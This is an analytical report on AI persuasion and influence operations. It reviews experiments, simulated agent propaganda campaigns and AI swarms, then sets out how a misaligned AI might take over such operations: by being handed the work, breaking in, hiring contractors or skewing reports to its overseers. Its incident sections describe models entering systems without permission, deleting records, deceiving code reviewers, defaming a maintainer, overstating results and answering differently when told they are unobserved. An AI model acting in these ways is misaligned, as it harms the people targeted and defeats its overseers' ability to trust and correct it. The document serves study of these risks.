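This may be because a chatbot can learn what matters to someone during the conversation. If an inland taxpayer tells a persona that she worries about her household bills, a file predicting that worry adds little. Personal data should help more when the persuader gets only one attempt or has to choose between very different arguments. In a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues, randomly chosen messages shifted opinion on a universal basic income about as clearly as the best-chosen ones, but opinion on an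 immigration policy moved clearly only when the researchers matched the message to the person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also describes the evidence as conflicting, and cites research in which AI messages written for a reader's psychological profile did significantly better than general ones.

GoLaxy's profiles would therefore probably improve each message only a little, even if they were as detailed as the company hoped. They could be more useful for deciding whom to approach. For example, a list of undecided voters would help an operator avoid people who had already made up their minds. None of these experiments measured that benefit, because the researchers had already chosen the participants.

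### The University of Zurich's undisclosed experiment

Only one well-known experiment tested AI behind false identities on people who did not know they were taking part. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where users state an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a point to anyone who changes their mind. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Linch, 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*).

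Linch, who wrote the review for the research organisation Forethought, reports that the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The researchers reported in their draft that about 18% of the comments tailored to the user and 17% of the untailored ones earned a delta, compared with roughly 3% of ordinary users' comments, so personal data made hardly any difference here either.

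After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish it, so nobody outside the team can check the data properly. The comparison with ordinary users is also imprecise, because many of them leave quick remarks without much effort, and the researchers did not randomly assign users to a human or an AI. The people who post there have asked to be persuaded. They give up nothing by awarding a delta, and nobody checked whether they still held their new view a month later. It is also unclear how much the invented identities helped, which is the main question about a persona such as Marta.

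Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, since an AI trying to seize power would also lie and would not ask for consent. That is a fair point about the setting, but it does not fix the problems with the measurements. Linch contrasts the result with an OpenAI test in which contractors' ratings placed GPT-4o's arguments for the same kind of forum at about the 78th percentile. The gap might come from the lies, or equally from comparing contractors' ratings with deltas.

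### When nobody has to listen

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most researchers measure what happens after they have made people pay attention. Participants read the chatbot's replies because the study requires it, whereas someone who comes across an influence operation's post has other things to do and can scroll past it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert persuasion during everyday use with a single openly persuasive conversation, on the same subject and with people from the same pool of users. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users. For some, the assistant spent the next eight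 weeks arguing against their view on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The single open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about ten times as much as the 0.05 points from eight weeks of quiet hints. The researchers also treated one question as a referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted 21 in every 100 voters to the chatbot's side, while the hints shifted about one, and that smaller effect could easily be due to chance.

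The hints failed partly because the assistant had few chances to give them. The researchers had picked basic income, a subject that touches on jobs, money and AI, and they paid users to hold at least ten conversations a week. Five weeks into the eight-week experiment, they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention of it. Those who did see one were not much more persuaded. A typical hint was 54 words long, in a conversation about something else, while the open chatbot wrote about 212 words on the subject.

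Users also rated the altered assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although the differences were small. An AI that argued harder would probably persuade more people but also drive more users away. The researchers deliberately kept the assistant restrained and changed only its instructions. They did not train it to persuade, so a determined company or a misaligned AI might be more persuasive.

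The American midterm elections of November 2026 offered a rougher test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that used AI to text voters. One was run by a West Virginia Democrat who disliked AI but lacked the staff to reach everyone. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that one campaign reported replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Between 10 and 20% of those who replied kept the conversation going for an hour or more.

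Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion did not affect the results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the at least $187 million that campaigns spent on AI-made advertisements, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and the money went to advertisements rather than conversations with an AI. The reply rate is better evidence, even though it comes from a single campaign.

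### How many people would change their minds

A simple formula helps to compare these findings with what influence operations do:

people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × change per engagement × share of the change that lasts

Engaging means reading the message properly or holding the conversation. Change per engagement is the net share of people who switch sides after doing so. This differs from a shift on a 100-point scale, because someone can move ten points and still vote as before. The 21 in 100 figure from the open conversation about basic income fits the formula because it counts hypothetical votes.

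Two examples are a bot network whose post appears in a million people's feeds and a chatbot that holds an open political conversation with a million people.

| Factor | Example A: posting network | Example B: chatbot in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 0.1% | 100% |
| Change per engagement | 14% | 21% |
| Share that lasts a month | 40% | 40% |
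| **People persuaded after a month** | **56** | **84,000** |

The 14% is based on the assumption that a post is about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation, as the 200-word messages were in the British study. This probably overstates the effect of a one-line complaint from an account with no profile picture. The 40% also comes from the British study. The 0.1% is a guess, since nobody has measured how many people read such posts carefully.

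The chatbot persuades 1,500 times as many people. Engagement accounts for a factor of 1,000, and better arguments account for the remaining factor of 1.5. Engagement would matter more than argument quality even if the AI were far more persuasive. If the post in Example A converted everyone who read it, it would persuade 400 people after a month. If one person in ten read it and the argument stayed the same, it would persuade 5,600.

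Example B's result depends just as heavily on its assumption that everyone agrees to talk. If only 1.7% did, as with the campaign's text messages, the chatbot would persuade about 1,400 people instead of 84,000. Based on the best estimate from the experiment on basic income, an assistant that dropped hints into a million users' conversations might shift the views of about 10,000 of them by the end of eight weeks, but the true number could be zero.

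In the earlier example of a referendum on port inspections, 50.4% of voters supported the bill. If the country had five million voters, the port scheduler would have to turn slightly more than 20,000 supporters against the bill. At the rates in Example A, a posting network would have to reach about 357 million supporters, over 140 times as many as there are. At the rates in Example B, about 240,000 conversations with supporters would be enough if they took place a month before the vote. But at a reply rate of 1.7%, the scheduler would have to text 14 million people to get that many conversations, which is more people than the country has.

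A state influence operation could pay to reach people. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Persuading 20,000 voters would therefore cost between about $1 million and $1.5 million, close to one month's budget for Project Lakhta in 2016. These estimates come from research on American campaigns that operate in the open, and a covert campaign might pay more. They also suggest that AI has made persuasion somewhat cheaper, but not nearly free, because reaching people still costs money.

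The formula counts one engagement per person and leaves out the opposing campaign and anyone who passes the argument on to a friend. Its change per engagement is probably too high for a bitterly contested issue, since the researchers chose basic income partly because opinions on it are easy to shift. An operation that aims only to change the subject for a week, as Storm-1516 did, doesn't need to persuade anyone in this sense.

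### Chatbots as a rival channel

A public chatbot already has the reach that covert networks lack. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users look for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. But most of their conversations are not about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, well into the midterm campaign. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

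People who ask a chatbot political questions have already chosen to engage, so a slanted answer might affect them more like an open conversation than a hint. They also tend to follow politics closely, which makes them harder to persuade. Very few people would probably ask a chatbot about a bill on port inspections, and an AI that raised the bill with someone planning a holiday would look odd.

Marta could bring it up without surprising anyone, since neighbours complain about local politics all the time. This supports the Advantage claim, that existing networks would add something an AI could not easily get otherwise. The size of that advantage depends on how many people in her town would stop and talk to her. The experiments do not show how many would, because none of them followed a persona through months of ordinary friendship. If a trusted neighbour got a reply from one person in five,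 she would do far better per person reached than any text campaign, but an operator would need hundreds like her to affect a national vote.

### How developers test for manipulation

OpenAI used to test how persuasive its models were before releasing them. Persuasion was a risk category in the Preparedness Framework it introduced in December 2023, and the tests included the contractors' ratings of GPT-4o's arguments. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. It said it would handle the problem through usage rules for its products, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. It was still publishing takedown reports as part of that approach in October 2026.

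This moves the main check from before a model's release to after it. That is reasonable if the danger is a propagandist, because a company can ban the propagandist's account. It is less suitable if the danger is a misaligned AI, because there might be no sign of any customer misusing the model.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability levels at which the company should strengthen its safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. Google DeepMind reported that November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level. Both Google DeepMind and OpenAI have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI,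 which commits them to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so OpenAI has not dropped the subject altogether.

How well AI persuades is hard to test, partly because a result from paid participants does not show what would happen to millions of users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* criticises earlier experiments for covering mostly public policy and mostly British and American participants. Those experiments also did not record how often models used manipulative tactics, or whether those tactics were what changed people's minds. How often a model attempts manipulation may not show how good it is at it.

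In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the model what to argue, so the results are evidence about what an AI could achieve but provide almost no evidence about the Motive claim. To test motive, a developer would have to give a model a goal that persuasion would help it achieve, without mentioning persuasion, and watch what it does.

Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits as a cheaper safeguard for popular assistants. These audits would check whether an assistant's answers were becoming more political. They would not work on a fake persona, because the auditors would first have to discover that it was fake.

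## AI agents acting on their own, and how control could pass to them

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the message and supplied the listener. A misaligned AI using an influence operation would itself have to decide what the accounts post, react when a platform deletes some of them and keep the campaign going for weeks. These tasks require an AI agent, a system that plans and takes a series of actions with tools, with little human direction.

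### A campaign with a simulated audience

Researchers at the University of Southern California and two other universities tested whether such agents can organise a campaign among themselves (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*). They built an imitation of X and filled it with 50 AI agents. Ten were operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Half shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model.

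The researchers compared three conditions and ran each three times, for 50 rounds. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they held a private discussion every five rounds. Each operator reviewed the results and proposed tactics, and a separate agent merged the proposals into a shared plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Regular planning |
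|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reposts that went to one another's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Original posts, from all users, that contained the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reposts by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that naming the teammates worked almost as well as regular planning. This is true of how the operators treated one another. One agent explained a repost by noting that the post "has already gained engagement from several teammates". But naming teammates increased reposts from ordinary users by only about 60% as much as planning did, so planning still helped the campaign spread.

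Operators who knew only the goal also reposted one another heavily. Fellow operators received 82% of their reposts. Random reposting would have given them about 18%, because nine of the other 49 accounts belonged to the campaign. The shared hashtag and message presumably made allies easy to recognise.

The agents may have had more help than the main result implies. The researchers write that they gave no coordination guidelines, but in their appendix they describe the second condition's prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". A random number generator also helped determine which actions each agent took, while the model wrote the content. The study is evidence that agents can run such a campaign, but not that they would choose to, because the researchers assigned it.

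The simulation's biggest limitation is its audience. The same model played both the operators and the people they were trying to influence, and a simulated user adopting a hashtag does not show that a real person would be persuaded. Even the simulated users could adopt the hashtag without agreeing with it. Real operations usually fail because hardly anyone sees their posts. The simulation almost removed that problem by making operators a fifth of the population and showing each user up to 100 posts a round.

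Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that the USC team later found consistent results with 500 agents. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, concludes that automated campaigns are "already technically possible". That is fair if it means agents can divide up and repeat a message, but a larger simulation cannot show that people would believe it. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, ran campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and measured changes in belief, but these beliefs were variables the researchers had defined for simulated people.

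Anthropic runs a more demanding test, in which a model must carry out a whole influence operation. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports that only two of the company's models completed more than half the tasks with their safeguards removed, and that both would still have needed "substantial human direction".

By September the results were much stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model runs a multi-week campaign on several simulated platforms, opening accounts, posting and tracking results. The platforms ban some of its accounts and limit how often it can post. In one scenario it tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it inflames divisions between groups. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with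 24 and 23.5 for the equivalent version of Mythos 5.

Those scores fell in the range that Anthropic associates with running a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. The company still called the result inconclusive, because the scores were close to the test's ceiling and other Claude models had played the audience. The normal version of Mythos 5.1 refused the task. The test is good evidence that a leading model can manage accounts and recover from bans, which is much of the work a contractor's staff do, but it doesn't show whether the model could win the trust of people in a real fishing town.

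### What would count as a swarm

An AI swarm is a group of AI agents that keep separate identities, share information and adapt together towards one goal, whereas a bot network repeats what its operators tell it to. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) lists five features of a malicious swarm. Its agents have lasting identities and memories, vary their tone while working towards shared objectives, adjust to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

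In a swarm of AI agents, one persona, Marta, could remember a conversation about tomatoes from last spring while another, a retired docker in the next town, tested a different argument. If his argument worked, Marta could change hers by that afternoon. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus, because people often take their opinions from what others around them seem to think. They say the harms depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments respond, and they expect some people to move to smaller groups or verified news outlets.

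They also raise the possibility that groups of agents might develop their own norms and abandon the constraints their designers gave them. An operator might then lose control of a swarm even if no single agent tried to escape. They base this on research on simulated groups of agents, which is a reason to test for the problem but doesn't show that any operator has had it.

The *Science* article predicts that swarms will be harder to detect because each account can write and behave differently. But in the California simulation, the AI operators' posts scored about 0.9 for similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical content, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users. Investigators looking for suspicious similarity would have found them quickly. Better models told to vary their writing would probably be harder to spot, but the simulation did not test that.

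In October 2026 Schroeder and another group of researchers proposed a graded definition in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper about Africa (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026). They treat having many agents, coordination, persistence, adaptation and collective agency as matters of degree. Collective agency means that the system can share out tasks and revise its tactics with less human direction. They place AI-enabled operations on a four-level scale. The examples in the last column below are not theirs.

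| Level | What the AI does | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or rewords messages for human operators | The Kenyan posts praising a minister |
| 2. Coordinated personas | Maintains different identities that spread matching material, mostly under human direction | The Malaysian election platform's fake X accounts |
| 3. Adaptive campaign | Changes messages or targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | The simulations; the Iranian exiles' shared agent had some of these features |
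| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its own intermediate objectives and reassigns tasks | None; the paper treats this level as speculative |

The fourth level matters most for loss of control. Suppose the contractor tells a swarm to defeat the harbour and lets it choose the steps. The swarm might adopt the intermediate goal of protecting its accounts and start discrediting a journalist who is investigating them. The contractor never chose that target and might have vetoed it.

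The October paper finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It predicts that mixed operations will come first, in which AI supplies volume and translation while people supply local knowledge, accounts and credibility. Models still work less well in many African languages than in English, which makes it harder both to fully automate operations in those languages and to detect fake accounts with software. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, so a swarm would have to reach many people indirectly, through radio or word of mouth.

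### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

An incident in February 2026 bears on whether an AI agent would turn to manipulation without being instructed to. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps decide which changes go into matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in Python. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement. According to PC Gamer, Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him, and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder". Willison (2026) reproduces the exchange in the post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

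The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. Shambaugh (2026) published the owner's account in his series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. By that account, the owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own reminders and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

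A file describing the agent's personality contained instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. It called the agent a "scientific programming God", but also included an instruction not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the owner did not know when some of the lines had appeared. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

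Nobody can check this account fully. Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the owner ordered or approved the post at 20%, and that a person was pretending to be an agent at 5%. The proposal, the attack and a later apology all came within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, which supports the first explanation. Willison thought the attack looked like something such an agent might do, but noted that an owner could easily prompt an agent to do it.

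If Shambaugh is right, the incident modestly supports the Motive claim, that persuasion would help a misaligned AI reach its aims. The agent had an ordinary job, a person stood in its way, and it tried to damage his reputation. The port scheduler would have the same reason to attack an inspector's reputation. But the agent may not have worked out that shaming Shambaugh would get its code accepted. It could have written the same post just by acting out the combative character in its personality file.

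The agent showed little skill. It wrote about 1,100 words quickly, but its posts contained obvious factual errors, and it later apologised. It also did not try to hide, publishing its attack on Shambaugh on its own blog and sending him the link. Only its owner's identity was hidden, and the owner left the agent running for six days after the attack.

### Claude models in other people's systems

More capable models have done more serious harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computers. It was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

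Claude Mythos 5 caused Anthropic the most concern. It published a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new software. One of the systems leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, then deleted some of the company's records.

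Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned exercise in any of the incidents, and no coordination between agents. It attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. When separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the evidence one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged that the systems were real in only about 1% of cases, and it kept describing the internet as a simulation.

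These models were misaligned in a narrower way than the port scheduler, because they pursued only the goals their testers gave them, though by means the testers would have rejected. An AI running an influence operation could fail similarly. If its operators told it to get more comments, it might switch from the harbour to whatever subject made people angriest, or start harassing residents.

One experiment suggests that early instructions might not prevent this. The researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder of which systems were off limits. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since then. A month-long campaign would involve thousands of steps.

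The incidents are much stronger evidence of skill, since the models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time and entered systems they had no permission to use. Yet Mythos 5 could not get a phone number to register an email address, and it failed to find money to buy one. Fake-account vendors charge about 10 cents for a phone verification, but an AI with no money cannot pay even that. This somewhat supports the Advantage claim, because an operation's existing accounts and budget would be worth more to such an AI than market prices suggest.

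Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence, but other results in the assessment are less reassuring. When investigators questioned Mythos 5 at various points in the replayed incident, it acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, but 27% when they described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Its written reasoning also led one of Anthropic's monitoring systems to classify the exercise as harmless, which could have happened without the model intending it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that researchers examining earlier versions of another model, Mythos Preview, found internal signs related to concealment and strategic manipulation.

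In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic now regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote. The same report also notes that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment, so the problem is not limited to one company.

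The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, which the September assessment does not cover. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. This is probably the episode in which Mythos 5 invented online identities to get malicious code accepted, because Anthropic's later re-creation of these cases tests whether a model deceives code reviewers. If so, it is the best evidence among these cases that a model will deceive strangers when doing so helps with a task.

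Newer models behave better but not reliably. Anthropic re-created the exercise with a simulated internet and recorded severely harmful actions in 82% of runs with Mythos 5, 31% with Opus 5 and 33% with Mythos 5.1. The two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, acted this way only after stating, correctly, that the situation was fake. An agent running personas in a real operation might wrongly conclude the same and treat a town's residents as characters in a test.

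### An AI that already does the work

None of these agents took over an influence operation. A misaligned AI could gain control of one most simply if the operators handed it the work. The harbour contractor, for example, might let an agent run Marta and 300 other personas while a manager looks at weekly totals. The AI would then have the accounts, the audience data and a reason to be using them, without having to take over anything.

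The nearest precedent comes from hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The case shows that a state-backed group will delegate most of an operation to an AI, but Claude was serving the hackers' aims, so it is not an example of an AI redirecting an operation.

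Influence operators have delegated less, and even in the most automated operations, people still chose which cause to promote. An AI running the harbour accounts would attract the least notice if it kept its message close to the official one, for example by claiming that meddling officials from the capital are ruining the ports. Developers' takedown reports don't describe any model doing this, but developers would probably have missed it if one had.

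### Breaking into an operation

States have taken over one another's covert systems before. In October 2019, British and American security agencies disclosed that Turla, a hacking group widely linked to Russian intelligence, had been using the tools and servers of an Iranian group to spy on organisations in at least 20 countries. The British agency thought the Iranians almost certainly did not know about this. Victims who traced the intrusions could have blamed Iran, and an AI using a state's network might be protected in the same way.

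The Turla case involved human hackers and espionage, which is easier to hide from the original owner than public posting. Turla could use the Iranian servers without changing what the Iranians saw on their screens. An AI using stolen personas would post in public, on accounts the contractor's staff check every day. It would also have to find an operation that is trying to stay hidden, and then keep its access when someone changed the passwords.

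The Claude incidents make the first step more believable than it was in 2019. They also show that break-ins can go unnoticed for months. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not identify it until August, although it had the full record of what the model did. But the targets were organisations that the models came across while working on an exercise. No public account describes an AI breaking into an influence operation or then running one.

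An AI with this much hacking skill might have less need to persuade anyone. If the port scheduler could break into a contractor's systems and stay there undetected for months, it could perhaps also enter the inspectors' systems and delete the record of a safety breach.

### Hiring a contractor

An AI could hire an influence contractor. These contractors are used to customers who hide their identity, and some have failed to check who was paying. Team Jorge's leader pitched his services to undercover journalists posing as clients, and local staff in Latin America apparently worked for an invented employer called "Mia Clark". Humans ran both deceptions, but the cases show that a false client or employer can survive some scrutiny.

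A safety test that OpenAI described in March 2023 is a small precedent for an AI recruiting a person under false pretences. GPT-4 asked an online worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight. Researchers had set up the test and helped the model, so it did not find and hire the worker on its own.

Money is the main obstacle. Team Jorge's leader wanted millions of euros to interfere in an election, while Mythos 5 could not get enough money to buy a phone number. Contractors may also want to meet a client, see company papers or receive money from a bank that checks its customers. An AI that already handles a company's purchasing would have a much easier time. If the port scheduler could approve payments to suppliers, a few invoices for "public relations" might go unnoticed until an auditor checked what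 the port had received in return.

As a client, the AI would not have to hide its instructions from the contractor's staff, who would expect to follow a client's wishes. But the payments would leave a trail back to the port, and people who discovered that their client was an AI might refuse to continue or try to blackmail its owner. There is no public record of an AI hiring an influence contractor on its own initiative.

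### Skewing the reports

The last route leaves people formally in charge. A risk report Anthropic published in April 2026 describes a general version of this danger, in which models that powerful organisations use heavily might exploit their position to influence decisions. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low. By September it had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low, citing uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

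Influence operations are unusually exposed to this problem because the officials overseeing them depend on reports they can rarely check. Suppose an AI compiles the harbour contractor's weekly results. It reports that posts attacking port inspectors draw three times as many reactions as posts about fishing, and recommends shifting the budget to the attacks. If the official agrees, people will write the posts, approve the payments and protect the operation under genuine orders, without the AI having stolen an account or spent any money.

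The closest precedent comes from human staff at the Social Design Agency, who apparently exaggerated their results to their Kremlin funders. AI systems already help write reports on results, as ChatGPT did for "Dark Clark" and the Chinese "cyber special operations". They also make false claims about their own results. Anthropic reported that in the 2025 cyberattack, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. This misled the hackers, but it appears to have been error rather than an attempt to steer them.

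An AI could steer its superiors only towards choices they would accept anyway. An official who wants the harbour stopped might fund attacks on port inspectors as a side issue, but would probably reject a campaign about a different country's fishing quotas. Clients could also catch a false report by checking it against a second source of figures, such as the platforms' own counts, but those who never check would have little protection.

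No known case involves an AI deliberately skewing an influence operation's reports, but that is weak evidence that it has never happened. A biased recommendation would be hard to tell apart from an honest mistake, and outside investigators seldom see internal reports. Of the four routes, skewing reports and being handed daily work require the least from an AI, because both rely on access that operators have practical reasons to grant. The other two, breaking in and hiring a contractor, require an AI to act well beyond its ordinary job and give more people a chance to notice.

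### Open-weight models and confinement

If the operation runs an open-weight model, no outside developer can watch it or cut off its access, and this affects all four routes. Anthropic scanned about 481 million of its transcripts for further incidents like those involving Mythos 5. A contractor running an open-weight model would probably keep fewer records and have less interest in searching them for signs of misalignment. Spreading work across hosted models can also weaken monitoring. MJ Rathbun's owner switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

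Open-weight models can do some of the work. The California simulation ran every agent on one, and the October paper on Africa cites experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware wrote short political messages in the voices of different personas. The paper cautions that nobody has tested such small models in a coordinated real-world campaign, and that cheap messages don't show what a complete campaign would cost. China's "cyber special operations" may already use larger open-weight models.

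AI models can also contain preferences that an operator did not choose. The October paper cites research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in the data used to train AI models. Further training on this material made open-weight models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. A contractor in another country might adopt such a model and spread its slant without noticing. This shows how someone else's aims could enter an operation without anyone breaking in, although it would not be a case of an AI pursuing power.

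Confinement makes it harder for control to pass to a model. A model on the contractor's servers has only the tools and permissions the contractor has given it. If it can write posts but cannot open accounts, send money or copy itself elsewhere, the staff can end its part in the operation by switching off a machine. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the leading closed ones, so they would probably be less able to escape than Mythos 5.

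However, several operations might run copies of the same model, and the copies could share a flaw. They might then push in the same direction without communicating, as the simulated operators did when they supported one another before they knew who their teammates were. Those operators had identical instructions, whereas real operations serve clients with conflicting goals, so any common effect would probably be much weaker. The port scheduler could not rely on this effect, because a copy of its model working on the harbour campaign would have no link to the port and might never learn that the inspection bill existed.
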